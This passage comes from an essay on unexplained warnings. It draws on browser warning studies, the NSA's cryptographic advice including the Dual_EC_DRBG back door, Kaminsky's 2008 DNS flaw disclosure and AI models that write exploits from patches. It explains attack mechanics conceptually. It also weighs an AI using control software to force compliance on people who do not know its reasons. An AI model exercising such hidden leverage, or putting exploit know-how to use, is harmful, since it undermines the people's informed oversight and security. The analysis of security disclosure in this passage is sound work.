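The AI could supply that number without the rest of the explanation. Saying "Years of safe cleaning would not show that this method is safe" reveals less than naming the temperature or the residue, and it protects the warning from the evidence most likely to discredit it, a long record of safe cleaning. But it does tell a poisoner that the conditions are unusual. It also makes the warning harder to refute even if the AI is wrong, so the managers would have to judge that claim, too, by the AI's record.

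### Obedience without understanding

In a laboratory study, Sunshine and colleagues showed SSL browser warnings to 100 people who were looking things up online. Between 55% and 100% of them ignored the warning, depending on its design and the website. Another team later repeated the study and got similar results, but 40% of the participants in the repeat study said that being in a laboratory had influenced their decision. People have less to lose when using a university's computer for an experiment than when checking a bank account at home.

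Felt and colleagues worked at Google and could test new warnings on real users. They wanted people to understand the danger and regarded obedience without understanding as second best. Their new text replaced a paragraph about certificates and operating systems with the title "Your connection is not private" and one sentence about attackers who might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit card details. In the new design, a bright blue button led back to safety, and the link to the site appeared only after users clicked a grey link marked "Advanced".

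The team used 7,537 short survey responses to measure whether people understood the text. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking your email might let a hacker read your email or give your computer malware. The first answer is correct, and 37.7% chose it with Chrome's old text. With the new text 49.2% did, which is no better than guessing. When asked what a hacker could see if they ignored a warning on a bank's website, most people wrongly chose everything on the list, including the documents on their own computer. They did better at judging which warnings were likely to be false. On average they thought an attack was more likely on a banking site than on a site for watching films, which is reasonable because a bank is less likely to configure its server badly. The new text did not improve these judgements.

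Between 24 June and 24 July 2014, the team then showed different versions of the warning to users of early releases of Chrome. The percentages are the share of warnings after which people stayed away from the site.

| Text | Design | Stayed away | Warnings shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% | 4,633 |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 4,528 |

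The new text added 1.2 percentage points and the new design another 26.2. When Google released the grey version to everyone, the share who stayed away rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty alone doesn't explain the improvement. In her slides on the experiment, Felt concluded that "Opinionated design works where text fails".

So a sender can greatly increase obedience while most people remain confused about the danger. This is the most encouraging result in the research on warnings for an AI that has to withhold its reasons. However, every version of the warning in the experiment gave some reason, either technical or plain. People may need a reason to be there even if they barely take it in, as the copying machine experiment suggests for small favours. In half of the cases, Chrome users decided what to do about an SSL warning within 2.1 seconds, which hardly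 left time to read the reason.

It is also unclear how much the extra obedience improved safety. Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings came from real attacks, so some of the people who stayed away were avoiding a harmless site with a configuration error. A design that steers people without informing them works equally well when the warning is wrong. The researchers were uneasy about this. They wanted to convince users, not trick them, and they watched Chrome's help pages for complaints from people who could not work out how to get past the warning.

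The design also depended on Google controlling the screen. The browser had already stopped the connection, so doing nothing was safe and continuing took at least two clicks. An AI that writes a report for a plant manager doesn't have this advantage, because the plant will keep using the old cleaning method until somebody decides to change it. An AI that helps run the plant's control software could have control like Google's. It might make the new method the default and require a supervisor's approval for the old one. That would probably get more compliance than any wording of the warning, but it would also give the AI a lot of power over people who don't know why it is using that power.

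### Why people test a warning

Sometimes a warning makes people want to find out more. Hsee and Ruan (2016), in *The Pandora Effect*, tested whether people would expose themselves to something unpleasant merely to resolve uncertainty. They left 54 students in a room, supposedly to wait for an experiment, with ten pens they were free to click. Some of the pens gave an electric shock of about 60 volts, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us*. Half of the students knew that the five pens with red stickers gave a shock and the five with green stickers did not. The other half saw ten yellow stickers and knew only that some pens would shock them.

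The students who didn't know which pens were live clicked about five on average, and those who knew clicked about three. Wanting to try one pen of each kind could explain only a small part of this gap. Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things* points out that a student who wants to do this needs only two clicks if the stickers show which is which, and more if they don't. If half of the yellow pens were live, finding one of each would take 2.7 clicks on average, only 0.7 more.

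Hsee and Ruan ran a second study to rule out this explanation. Every student now had ten red, ten green and ten yellow pens, so anyone who wanted to compare a shock with no shock could click one red and one green. The students clicked 42% of the yellow pens and 14% of the others.

Pacific Standard's *Aren’t You Dying to Know What This Story Is About?* describes a third study, in which 53 students were shown 48 buttons on a screen. Some buttons played the sound of nails on a chalkboard and some played running water, and those marked with a question mark could play either. Students who saw mostly question marks clicked about 39 buttons, while those who saw mostly labelled buttons clicked about 28. The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* adds that students who clicked more felt worse afterwards.

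The harm in the first study was smaller than one would infer from the number of clicks. When half the pens are live, five clicks produce about two and a half shocks. Students who knew which pens were live still clicked about two of the live (red) pens and only one harmless (green) pen, so uncertainty added roughly half a shock per student. Presumably they preferred the live pens because they wanted to know what the shock felt like, and a pen left in a university waiting room was unlikely to do them serious harm.

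People are probably much less willing to satisfy their curiosity about a gas that could kill them, but a warning without a reason doesn't always let them judge how bad the outcome could be. If the AI says only that the cleaning method is "unsafe", an engineer may imagine a mild irritant and run a small trial. Saying that the method produces a lethal gas would discourage the trial, but it would also reveal to a poisoner what the tanks can produce, which is a large part of the secret. The AI could compromise by saying that a small trial could kill whoever runs it, without mentioning gas.

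Hsee and Ruan also ran an online study in which people could click on obscured pictures to reveal unpleasant insects such as centipedes and cockroaches. Those who first had to predict how they would feel about their choice clicked on fewer pictures and ended up happier. According to the Association for Psychological Science, this suggests that thinking about consequences may weaken curiosity. A company could apply this without risking the secret by requiring engineers to write down what would happen if the warning were true before they test a procedure the AI warned against.

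### Warnings as a threat to freedom

Reactance, as well as curiosity, can lead people to do what a warning advises against. Psychologists define reactance as the urge to regain a freedom that seems to be under threat. Someone who feels it wants the forbidden thing because it is forbidden, even if there is nothing left to find out. In 1996 Brad Bushman and Angela Stack reported that warning labels made violent television programmes more attractive than information labels did. An information label describes the content and leaves the decision to the viewer, while a warning label also advises the viewer what to do.

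If that difference holds more widely, it is a problem for unexplained warnings. The usual remedy for reactance is to give people the facts and let them choose, but the sender of an unexplained warning has ruled this out. Without the reason, the warning is mostly an instruction. The AI can still leave people some choice without revealing anything about the residue, for example by offering three safe cleaning methods instead of one, or by letting each plant decide when to switch within the next six months.

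Television is a favourable setting for reactance, though, because many people enjoy violent programmes and lose nothing by watching one. A plant manager warned against a solvent has no particular desire to use it. Reactance seems more likely where people already value the freedom that the warning threatens, as a scientist does when an AI advises against a line of research but won't discuss why. Curiosity and professional pride would also push the scientist to pursue the research.

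### Which results apply to warnings from an AI

The people in these experiments were responding to signs, strangers, experimenters and browsers. None of them had to decide whether to believe a machine that might know more than any human expert, so how well a result applies to AI depends on what caused it. The effort needed to comply with a warning should affect people in much the same way whoever sends it. An AI that wants people to obey its warning should therefore try to find an easy substitute for the dangerous practice. It can describe the substitute fully, since the instructions for a safe method need not reveal what was wrong with the old one.

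False alarms may hurt an AI's credibility more than that of other senders, because the same system can warn millions of people about thousands of subjects. A browser that is too cautious about website certificates mainly makes people doubt browser warnings. But someone who has seen an AI hesitate over harmless questions about medicine or chemistry may also distrust its warning about a tank.

Nearly all of these researchers measured average compliance, which is also the wrong measure for some dangers. Google could count it as a success when 62% of users stayed away from a suspicious site, because each person who clicked through mostly risked their own data. But when one person can release a danger on everybody, a single person testing the warning is enough to cause the harm. Suppose 300 laboratories receive a warning about an experiment, and each independently has a 1% chance of trying it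 to find out the reason for the warning. The chance that none of them tries it is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a warning that 99% of recipients obey would have about a 95% chance of failing. If hardly anybody would have thought of the experiment without the warning, it would be safer to say nothing, or to approach only the few laboratories already doing similar work.

An experimenter could test much of this directly by adapting Langer's copying-machine study. Engineers would review a realistic industrial procedure and receive the same warning from either an AI or a human expert. The warning would come with no reason, a general reason or a full one, and the alternative would be either cheap or expensive. The experimenter would record what the engineers did, including how many tried to work out or test the withheld reason for themselves. Testing all 12 combinations with about 100 people in each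 would take some 1,200 engineers, far more than Langer recruited.

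## Unexplained advice from the US National Security Agency, 1975 to 2015

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and also helps to protect American ones, and these two jobs can conflict. When it advised companies on encryption, it could draw on secret research that they had no way to check, and between the 1970s and 2015 it repeatedly gave advice without reasons. Most of this advice told people what to use rather than what to avoid, but they faced the same problem as people given an unexplained warning. Some of the advice protected them and some made them easier to spy on, and for years they could not tell which was which.

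### The tables in the Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages of its cash machines. In 1977 IBM's design became a US national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES encrypts a message in blocks of 64 bits, using a secret 56-bit key. It scrambles each block in 16 rounds. In each round, eight lookup tables called S-boxes each replace six bits with four. The rest of the cipher is so regular that an attacker could undo it with simple algebra, so its strength depends on the S-boxes.

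The government published the tables but not IBM's reasons for choosing them. Because the NSA had advised IBM, many people suspected that the tables hid a weakness known only to the agency.

The first good evidence against this came around 1990, when Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, described a new way to attack such ciphers. The attacker gets the machine that holds the secret key to encrypt two messages that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes in the key by flipping a message bit wherever the key has a 1. The same key flips the same positions in both messages, so the difference between them stays as it was. If ⊕ stands for this flipping, a and b are the messages and k is the key, then:

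(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker can therefore follow the difference into a table without knowing the key. A perfectly even table would turn a given input difference into each of the 16 possible output differences equally often, for 2 of the 32 input pairs with that difference. Real tables are less even. In the first DES table, one input difference leads to the same output difference in 8 of the 32 pairs. An attacker can chain such likely differences from round to round to predict how the two encrypted messages should differ at the end. A pair that fits the prediction reveals something about the key.

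The method broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, but was far less effective against the full cipher. Coppersmith (1994) explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the best available pattern holds over two rounds about once in 234 tries, and the attacker needs it to hold over 12 rounds, or six times in a row. That takes 234⁶ tries, or about 160 trillion messages, all encrypted by the victim's machine.

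Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the tables, revealed that IBM's team had known about the attack by 1974, had called it the "T attack", and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design rules secret because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. Coppersmith had an interest in defending his work, but the tables resist the attack much better than random ones would, which supports his account.

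The secrecy did harm even though the advice was sound. The advice protected only users of DES. In 1988 and 1990, researchers used the ideas that IBM had withheld to break versions of FEAL, a cipher designed by the Japanese telephone company NTT. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui found another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which no design rule that Coppersmith could recall had fully anticipated. Outsiders might have noticed this gap sooner if they had known the rules.

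The NSA also weakened DES. It tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Removing eight bits made it 256 times quicker to try every possible key. In 1994, Coppersmith still considered trying every key the easiest way to break DES, ahead of both newer attacks. A short key would suit an agency that expected to have more computing power than anyone else. The harm came from the key length, whose effect anyone could calculate, and not from the tables, which critics had suspected but nobody outside could evaluate.

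In 1995 the agency again gave protective advice without reasons when it slightly changed the Secure Hash Algorithm, which it had proposed in 1993. The algorithm reduces a document of any length to a short fingerprint for use in digital signatures. About a decade later, researchers found a fast way to produce two documents with the same fingerprint under the original version, which would let a forger move a signature from one to the other. The changed version, SHA-1, resisted that attack, so anyone who had followed the unexplained instruction to replace the original was better off. Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, think the NSA had probably found the attack first.

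### The seeds of the NIST curves

In December 1995 an American standards committee was arguing about elliptic-curve cryptography, which supporters of the rival RSA method called untested. According to Koblitz and Menezes, the NSA's representative left the room to make a phone call. He came back and announced that the agency considered elliptic curves secure enough for every US government agency, including the Federal Reserve. He gave no technical reasons, and the committee approved the standards.

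Some curves are much weaker than others, and in 1997 mathematicians published a new weak class. The committee wanted curves chosen at random, because a random curve is unlikely to belong to any rare class that somebody might discover later. Checking a random curve was still difficult in 1997, so the NSA offered to supply some. The curves that NIST later adopted have the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

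where p is a fixed prime number. To obtain b, the agency put an arbitrary number, the seed, through SHA-1. Nobody knows how to run SHA-1 backwards, so the NSA could not have started with a weak curve and worked out a seed for it. But it could have tried one seed after another until a curve with a secret weakness turned up, and it published the seeds without saying where they came from.

Koblitz and Menezes thought this very unlikely. If the NSA could break one in a trillion of the curves that everybody else considered safe, it could have found one by trying about 2⁴⁸ seeds. But about 2²⁰⁹ curves of P-256's size would then be weak, and no outside researcher had discovered such a large family in almost 20 years. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange later described a more efficient search that could have found a curve in a much smaller family, though it would have needed about 2⁷⁰ candidates.

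Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who generated the seeds, said he had made them from a joking English sentence, something like "Jerry deserves a raise", but had forgotten the exact words. He died in 2023. That year Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, offered $12,288 to anyone who could find the sentence, or triple that if the winner gave the money to charity.

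Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) shows that the seeds came from timestamps, not a sentence. Faridi's *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026) reports that an employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the supposed sentence, and that Claude solved it in less than 30 minutes. Solinas's program had set a standard random-number generator, drand48, to the current time in seconds and tested its output until it found suitable curves. The seed for P-256 was the 1,842nd candidate from a run that began at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

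*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) confirmed the result with a separate program that reproduces the seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so the match cannot be a coincidence. About half of the suitable curves from these runs never appeared in the standard, and nobody knows why. Valsorda allowed for this by supposing that the NSA could pick any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 curves from each. That gives 63 million × 16, or about a billion possibilities (2³⁰), far too few for the search that Bernstein and Lange had described.

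The finding shows that the seeds were not sabotaged in the most plausible way, but it cannot rule out an attack that works on every curve of the same size. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) interprets a warning the agency issued that December as referring to such an attack.

The NSA had no dangerous secret to protect and could have published the timestamps in 1999 without helping any attacker. But apparently nobody kept a record, and Solinas's honest recollection led people to search for the wrong thing. Outsiders could not tell poor record-keeping from deliberate secrecy. Koblitz and Menezes saw no plausible reason to distrust the curves, but they recommended replacing them, partly because so many people distrusted them.

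### A random-number generator with a back door

Suspicion of the curves grew because the NSA really had sabotaged something else. Encryption software needs random numbers for its secret keys, and someone who can predict the numbers can calculate the keys. NIST's standard for producing them offered four methods, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s that changes at every step:

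1. Multiply P by s. The horizontal coordinate of the result is a new number, r.
2. Multiply Q by r. The horizontal coordinate of the result, without its first 16 bits, is the output.
3. Multiply P by r. The horizontal coordinate of the result is the next s.

In 2007 two Microsoft researchers pointed out a danger. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, observed that some number e must exist for which P = eQ. An attacker who knows e can take one block of output, try all 65,536 values of the missing 16 bits, and so recover the point rQ. Multiplying that point by e gives

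e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP

and the horizontal coordinate of rP is the next s. The attacker can then calculate everything the generator will produce. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* puts the amount of output needed at 32 bytes, about as much as a short line of text.

Calculating e from P and Q means solving the problem whose difficulty makes elliptic curves secure. But whoever chooses the points can choose e first and derive one point from the other. The standard did not explain where Q came from. Others had noticed this without drawing public attention to it. A patent application by the company Certicom had described how a court could hold e and release it to the government with a search warrant.

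This advice was easy to reject. The other three methods in the standard were about 1,000 times faster, so users lost nothing by avoiding Dual_EC_DRBG, and even a small chance of a back door was enough reason to avoid it. Schneier (2007), in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, advised against using it "under any circumstances" and called on NIST and the NSA to explain themselves. The standard let users generate their own points, but a product could get government certification only if it used the NSA's.

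In September 2013 the New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showed that the agency had put a back door in Dual_EC_DRBG. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had secretly paid the company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in a widely used toolkit. RSA did not deny the payment but said it would never take a bribe to weaken its customers' security. In April 2014, NIST's *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1* removed the generator, and the final version followed in 2015. The leak came six years after the public demonstration, and without Snowden it might still be unclear whether the NSA had put in a back door.

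### The advice of August 2015

The NSA had urged organisations to move from RSA to elliptic curves since 2005. In August 2015 it told those that had not switched to avoid spending much on the move and to prepare for post-quantum methods instead. After people asked for clarification, the agency issued a revised statement that elliptic curves were "not the long term solution many once hoped", citing progress in quantum computing. It also dropped P-256 from its recommended list without comment, kept the larger P-384, and continued to allow RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits.

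The NSA did give a reason for this advice, but many cryptographers doubted it was the real one. By the usual estimates, RSA-3072 and P-256 are equally hard to break with ordinary computers, and a large quantum computer would break both. Koblitz and Menezes examined the competing explanations. The table adds what each explanation would have meant for a company that still used RSA.

| Possible motive | What the company should have done |
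|---|---|
| The NSA had a better attack on elliptic curves | Keep RSA, or use larger curves |
| It could break RSA and wanted people to stay with it | Move to elliptic curves at once |
| It could break post-quantum methods and wanted a rushed switch | Wait for well-tested standards |
| It expected quantum computers soon | Prepare for post-quantum methods |
| It wanted government agencies to save their budgets | Decide by its own budget |
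| It wanted Russia and China to waste money on quantum computers | Ignore the advice |
| It wanted to distance itself from elliptic curves after Dual_EC_DRBG | Follow outside experts |

The advice was clear, but recipients who doubted the stated reason could justify almost any response to it. Koblitz and Menezes were sceptical of most of the technical explanations. The Snowden documents contained no sign that the NSA was ahead of outsiders in attacking RSA or elliptic curves, and its quantum computer was part of a programme with a budget of only $79.7 million. An NSA official attributed the advice to government budgets, but the agency's statement addressed the general public. To Koblitz and Menezes, the agency's failure to consult NIST and the surprise of even its own defensive researchers suggested a political motive.

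They did take one technical possibility fairly seriously, that the NSA had a faster attack on elliptic curves. The number of steps in the best known attack is about the square root of the number of points on the curve, or 2¹²⁸ for P-256. If the NSA had a method that took only the cube root, it could break P-256 in about 2⁸⁵ steps but would still need 2¹²⁸ for P-384. That would explain why the agency dropped P-256 and kept P-384. Ordinary caution would also explain it, since a larger curve leaves more room for future improvements in known attacks.

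Eleven years later, the question is still open. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) argues that the agency already knew of a weakness in 256-bit curves, and cites the exemption for RSA as evidence. The argument fits the pattern of the advice, but no document supports it. SMBlog accepts the simpler explanation that the NSA had started to worry about quantum computers.

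### Telling protection from sabotage

When they first appeared, the DES tables and the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG looked much the same, because both were unexplained numbers in an official standard that the NSA had helped to shape. One of the designers of DES explained its tables 17 years after the standard was adopted, and no one traced the seeds for NIST's curves until 26 years after NIST published the curves. Most recipients had to decide much earlier whether to accept the numbers.

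The agency's track record was also a poor guide. Koblitz and Menezes argue that the NSA's defensive side was strong in the 1990s, when the agency produced the curves, but lost influence to the spying side after the attacks of September 2001. Anyone who trusted Dual_EC_DRBG because earlier advice had turned out well was relying on the record of what was in effect a different agency. Retraining an AI could make its track record out of date in the same way.

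Receivers could learn more by asking what a dishonest sender stood to gain. The NSA approved the P-256 and P-384 curves for classified government messages. If the curves had been weak, Russian or Chinese mathematicians might have discovered the flaw and read American secrets, and this risk made the NSA's advice more credible. With Dual_EC_DRBG, only someone who knew e could predict the output, so the agency could recommend the generator to its own government at little risk. Cryptographers could see this difference in the published designs without knowing the NSA's reasons. The managers of the chemical plants could likewise ask who would benefit if they changed their cleaning method, even if they could not ask why the method was dangerous.

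### Constants that anyone can retrace

Cryptographers responded to such suspicions by choosing constants in ways that outsiders can repeat. A designer who needs an arbitrary number might take the first digits of pi, or the smallest number that passes a published list of tests. Cryptographers call these "nothing-up-my-sleeve" numbers. They also call a whole design "rigid" if its designers state their goals and then make only the choices that follow from them, which leaves little freedom to hide a weakness.

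The remedy reduces that freedom without eliminating it. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) finds that even when others can retrace every choice, a saboteur can still select a curve with a weakness that affects one curve in a million. The saboteur can use pi or another famous constant, and one respectable hash function or another. Twenty such either-or choices produce more than a million curves, each with a plausible justification. Valsorda similarly considers rigidity overrated because reasonable people disagree about which choice is best.

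Retraceable constants also work only where the choice is arbitrary. IBM could not have justified the DES tables this way, because the tests the tables had to pass would have revealed the attack. An AI that warns about the cleaning method has the same problem. If it hid that method among nine decoys selected by a public rule, anyone could spot the one that the rule had not selected. But the AI could use a public rule to choose the replacement, such as by telling every plant to use the cheapest safe method on a list that their regulator had already published. Anyone could then check how it had made the choice, whereas managers told to buy one particular solvent might wonder whether the AI favoured the manufacturer.

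## The 2008 internet naming flaw and the rules for disclosing software flaws

In July 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky asked operators across the internet to install a repair immediately and promised to explain why about a month later. The NSA, by contrast, never said when, or whether, it would explain its advice. People who find software flaws often make bargains like Kaminsky's, so they have long experience of withholding details for a limited time.

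### A repair designed to hide the flaw

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns the name of a website into the numerical address that computers use. Your computer usually gets this address from a server at your internet provider, which looks it up on other servers and stores it for a while. Early in 2008, Kaminsky found a practical way to make such a server store a false address. A criminal could then send everyone who relied on that server to a fake copy of their bank's website. *Researcher offers insight into DNS flaw* (Vamosi, 2008) reports that Kaminsky had not been looking for a security problem.

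*Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008) reconstructs what happened next. CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software flaws, heard about the flaw on 19 March. On 31 March, Kaminsky met at Microsoft with engineers from the main DNS suppliers. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*, some of them boarded their flights without knowing what the flaw was. CERT then contacted about 150 vendors. Its first message gave no details and was meant only to find out which vendors had written their own DNS software.

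Attackers often find a flaw by studying its repair, so the engineers chose a repair that would disguise which flaw it fixed. A DNS server recognises a genuine answer partly by a random number with 65,536 possible values, which specialists already knew was too few. The repair added a second unpredictable number, which multiplied the possibilities by about 16,000. This made answers harder to forge by any method, so the repair revealed little about Kaminsky's. The vendors all released it on 8 July because an early release by one would have exposed the others' customers.

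### Thirteen days of secrecy

When Kaminsky announced the repair, he asked other researchers not to speculate publicly about the flaw. He planned to explain it on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

Some experts doubted that the warning was important, partly because the disguise worked well. On 9 July a member of a network operators' mailing list asked whether anything had changed apart from vendors "announcing a fix for an old problem". Weimer (2008) complained in a reply to another member, *DNS vulnerability CVE-2008-1447/VU#800113*, that CERT's notice to vendors had been just as unhelpful, because it made the flaw look like good research with little practical importance, and that some software makers had not acted on it.

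Austria's national response team, CERT.at, knew no more than these sceptics but took the warning seriously. *Patching Nameservers* (Lendl and Kaplan, 2008) explains that the team assumed the danger was grave because so many vendors had coordinated their releases. The joint release was evidence that the flaw was serious, since competing companies would hardly have worked together in secret for three months over a trivial one.

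Kaminsky won over other doubters by telling them the secret. Bitdefender describes these briefings as an attempt to restore his credibility. Thomas Ptacek, of the security company Matasano, had publicly questioned the warning, but after a private briefing he told people to install the repair. He had become a trusted reviewer, and his earlier criticism made him more persuasive. But each briefing also added to the number of people who could leak the secret.

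On 21 July Halvar Flake, a specialist in taking software apart to see how it works, published a guess about the flaw. According to *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?* (natron, 2008), the guess was close but incomplete. Matasano then confirmed it on its blog and supplied the missing details, apparently by accident. It soon removed the post, but natron's news-reading software had already saved a copy. The confirmation would have helped attackers even without the extra details, because it showed them which of many theories to pursue.

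The secret lasted 112 days after the meeting at Microsoft and 13 days after the announcement, out of a planned 29. Bruce Schneier wrote in *The DNS Vulnerability* (Schneier on Security, 2008) that he was surprised it had lasted so long when so many people knew it. On 23 July, attack code appeared in Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing and breaking into computers. By 30 July, CERT had confirmation that attackers were using the flaw.

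### Did the explanation make people act?

The leak allows a rough comparison between an unexplained warning and an explained one. Lendl and Kaplan measured how many Austrian DNS servers had the repair, and Lendl (2008) added figures from after the leak. Joffe (2008), in *DNS issue accidentally leaked?*, surveyed servers that accept questions from anyone. Kaminsky ran a web page where visitors could test their server, and eWeek's *Researcher Urges Prompt Patch to Fix DNS Flaw* and VentureBeat reported the results. Prince (2008), in *One in Four DNS Servers Unpatched for Kaminsky Security Flaw, Study Finds*, gives the share of servers still unpatched in November.

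| Date in 2008 | Group | Still unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July | Austrian servers | about 85% |
| 8–13 July | Visitors to Kaminsky's test page | 86% |
| 21 July | Busy Austrian servers | 66% |
| About 21 July | Open servers that answered Joffe's survey | about 74% |
| After the leak | Visitors to Kaminsky's test page | more than half |
| 27 July | Busy Austrian servers | 62% |
| November | Servers across the internet | about 25% |

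The groups are too different for the table to show a single trend, but the two figures for busy Austrian servers can be compared. In the six days after the leak, operators could read the explanation, see working attack code and follow the story in the press, yet the unprotected share fell by only four percentage points. Faber found a similar pattern in another group of servers, 62% of which were vulnerable at the start. That share fell by about 10 points in the first week and 8 points a week after that, and the decline did not obviously speed up when the details came out.

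Most operators who delayed were therefore probably not waiting for a reason. The research on warning labels also found that the effort of complying often matters more than the warning's content. But the operators who were easiest to persuade had already installed the repair by 21 July, and an explanation on the first day might have persuaded more of the others.

Faber concluded that the secrecy had worked, because attacks began only after the details came out, when many servers already had the fix. CircleID reported that 70% of Fortune 500 companies had fixed their mail servers by the time of the August talk, and that Kaminsky said he would do the same again.

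### From repair to attack in under a day

Kaminsky's plan gave operators a month because he expected attackers to need time to work out the flaw. AI systems can now do much of that work. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues gave Anthropic's model a list of 100 known Linux flaws that already had repairs. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them. One complicated attack took less than a day and cost under $2,000. A skilled researcher would traditionally have needed days or weeks.

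The repairs were more than a year old, so the model may have learned something about these flaws in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because the model wrote equally sophisticated attacks on previously unknown flaws. The earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of repaired Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

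Figures for real attacks look even worse, but they don't measure how quickly attackers can work out a flaw from its repair. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time from a repair to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025. A negative number means attackers typically struck before a repair existed, so they must have found the flaw some other way. Most of the fall also happened before AI models could write attacks like these.

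Both trends leave less time for an unexplained warning to work. In 2008, more than half of the servers in Faber's group were still vulnerable after the first week. If attackers had needed only a day to work out the flaw from the repair, keeping quiet for a month would have protected very few servers. Carlini and colleagues therefore urge users and administrators to turn on automatic updates wherever they can, and software distributors to release repairs faster.

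### Full disclosure, secrecy and deadlines

Security researchers argued for decades about what to do with a newly discovered flaw. Supporters of full disclosure wanted to publish all the details immediately, so that users could protect themselves and vendors could not ignore the problem. Their opponents wanted to tell only the vendor, because publication can help attackers exploit the flaw before a fix exists. But if the vendor does nothing, secrecy leaves users exposed without their knowing it.

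Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise. The finder tells the vendor first and publishes the details after a repair or a set time. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a repair. If they do, the team waits another 30 days before publishing. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline (Google Project Zero, 2019). By 2020 vendors were fixing 97.7% of the flaws the team reported in time (Willis, 2020). The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 gives vendors guidance on receiving reports and publishing advice to users, but doesn't impose a deadline like Project Zero's.

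A disclosure deadline limits how long people have to take a warning on trust. It also gives the sender a reason to be careful, because everyone will soon be able to check the warning. But a deadline only works if somebody can remove the danger in time, which may be impossible for a flaw in the mathematics of encryption.

### Announcing a flaw without describing it

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also been testing a much earlier announcement. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025) explains that the notice is mainly for companies that build other firms' components into their own products. A chip maker may finish a repair long before the phone makers that use the chip pass it on to their customers. Phone makers that see the notice know to start asking the chip maker about the repair.

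Willis expects the notices to draw more attention to unfixed flaws but says they won't help attackers, because they contain no technical details. In the online discussion *Project Zero* (2025), a user called woodruffw disagreed. A small, stable project may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could affect security, so anyone who knows a fix is coming can probably spot it as soon as it appears. This is an attention hazard, and it grows as AI makes it easier to examine every change.

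Schneier had mixed feelings about the trial. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) objects that the notices omit a flaw's severity, which could cause needless panic, and that Google is not a neutral party. Google competes with Apple, Microsoft and Samsung, all of which appear in the notices, but its own products appear too. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero (2026) listed six of that year's reported flaws as past their deadline, five of them in Android or Google's Pixel phones.

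The list also had 57 resolved flaws and 44 that vendors still had time to fix. The list doesn't show whether the trial is getting repairs to users sooner, as intended. For 46 of the 57 resolved flaws, the date when the first user's device received protection is "Unknown", and there is no comparison group of flaws that the team kept quiet about.

These notices are also less useful to most people than Kaminsky's warning, which came with a repair to install. Someone who reads that their phone has an unspecified flaw can only wait for a repair.

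### How a cryptographic commitment works

Someone who withholds the details of a danger can still prove later that they had them all along. They publish a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint of the secret document, and release the document itself when it is safe. Suppose the AI that found the tank danger wants to commit to which of ten cleaning procedures on a public list is dangerous. Real commitments use functions such as SHA-3, but simple arithmetic shows the idea:

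1. The AI writes down the procedure's number, 7, followed by a random number, 4821. Together they make 74821.
2. It squares 74821, divides the result by 10,007 and publishes the remainder, 6,059, as the fingerprint.
3. Once the plants have changed their methods, it publishes 74821. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get 6,059.

If the AI later claimed that it had meant procedure 3, people would calculate the fingerprint of 34821, get 3,886 and know that it had changed its story. Without the random number, a poisoner could discover the secret by calculating the fingerprints of the numbers 1 to 10 and seeing which one matched. With numbers this small, though, a dishonest AI could find a different random number that made procedure 3 fit. SHA-3 prevents this by producing fingerprints so long that nobody knows how to find two documents that share one, or how to work backwards from a fingerprint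 to the document.

### Anthropic's commitments to unpatched flaws

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues had a problem like Kaminsky's. They said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, but more than 99% of the flaws had not been fixed yet, so they could not show most of their evidence. They published 15 SHA-3 fingerprints of reports and attack programs for flaws in web browsers, Linux, a smartphone lock screen and other software. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

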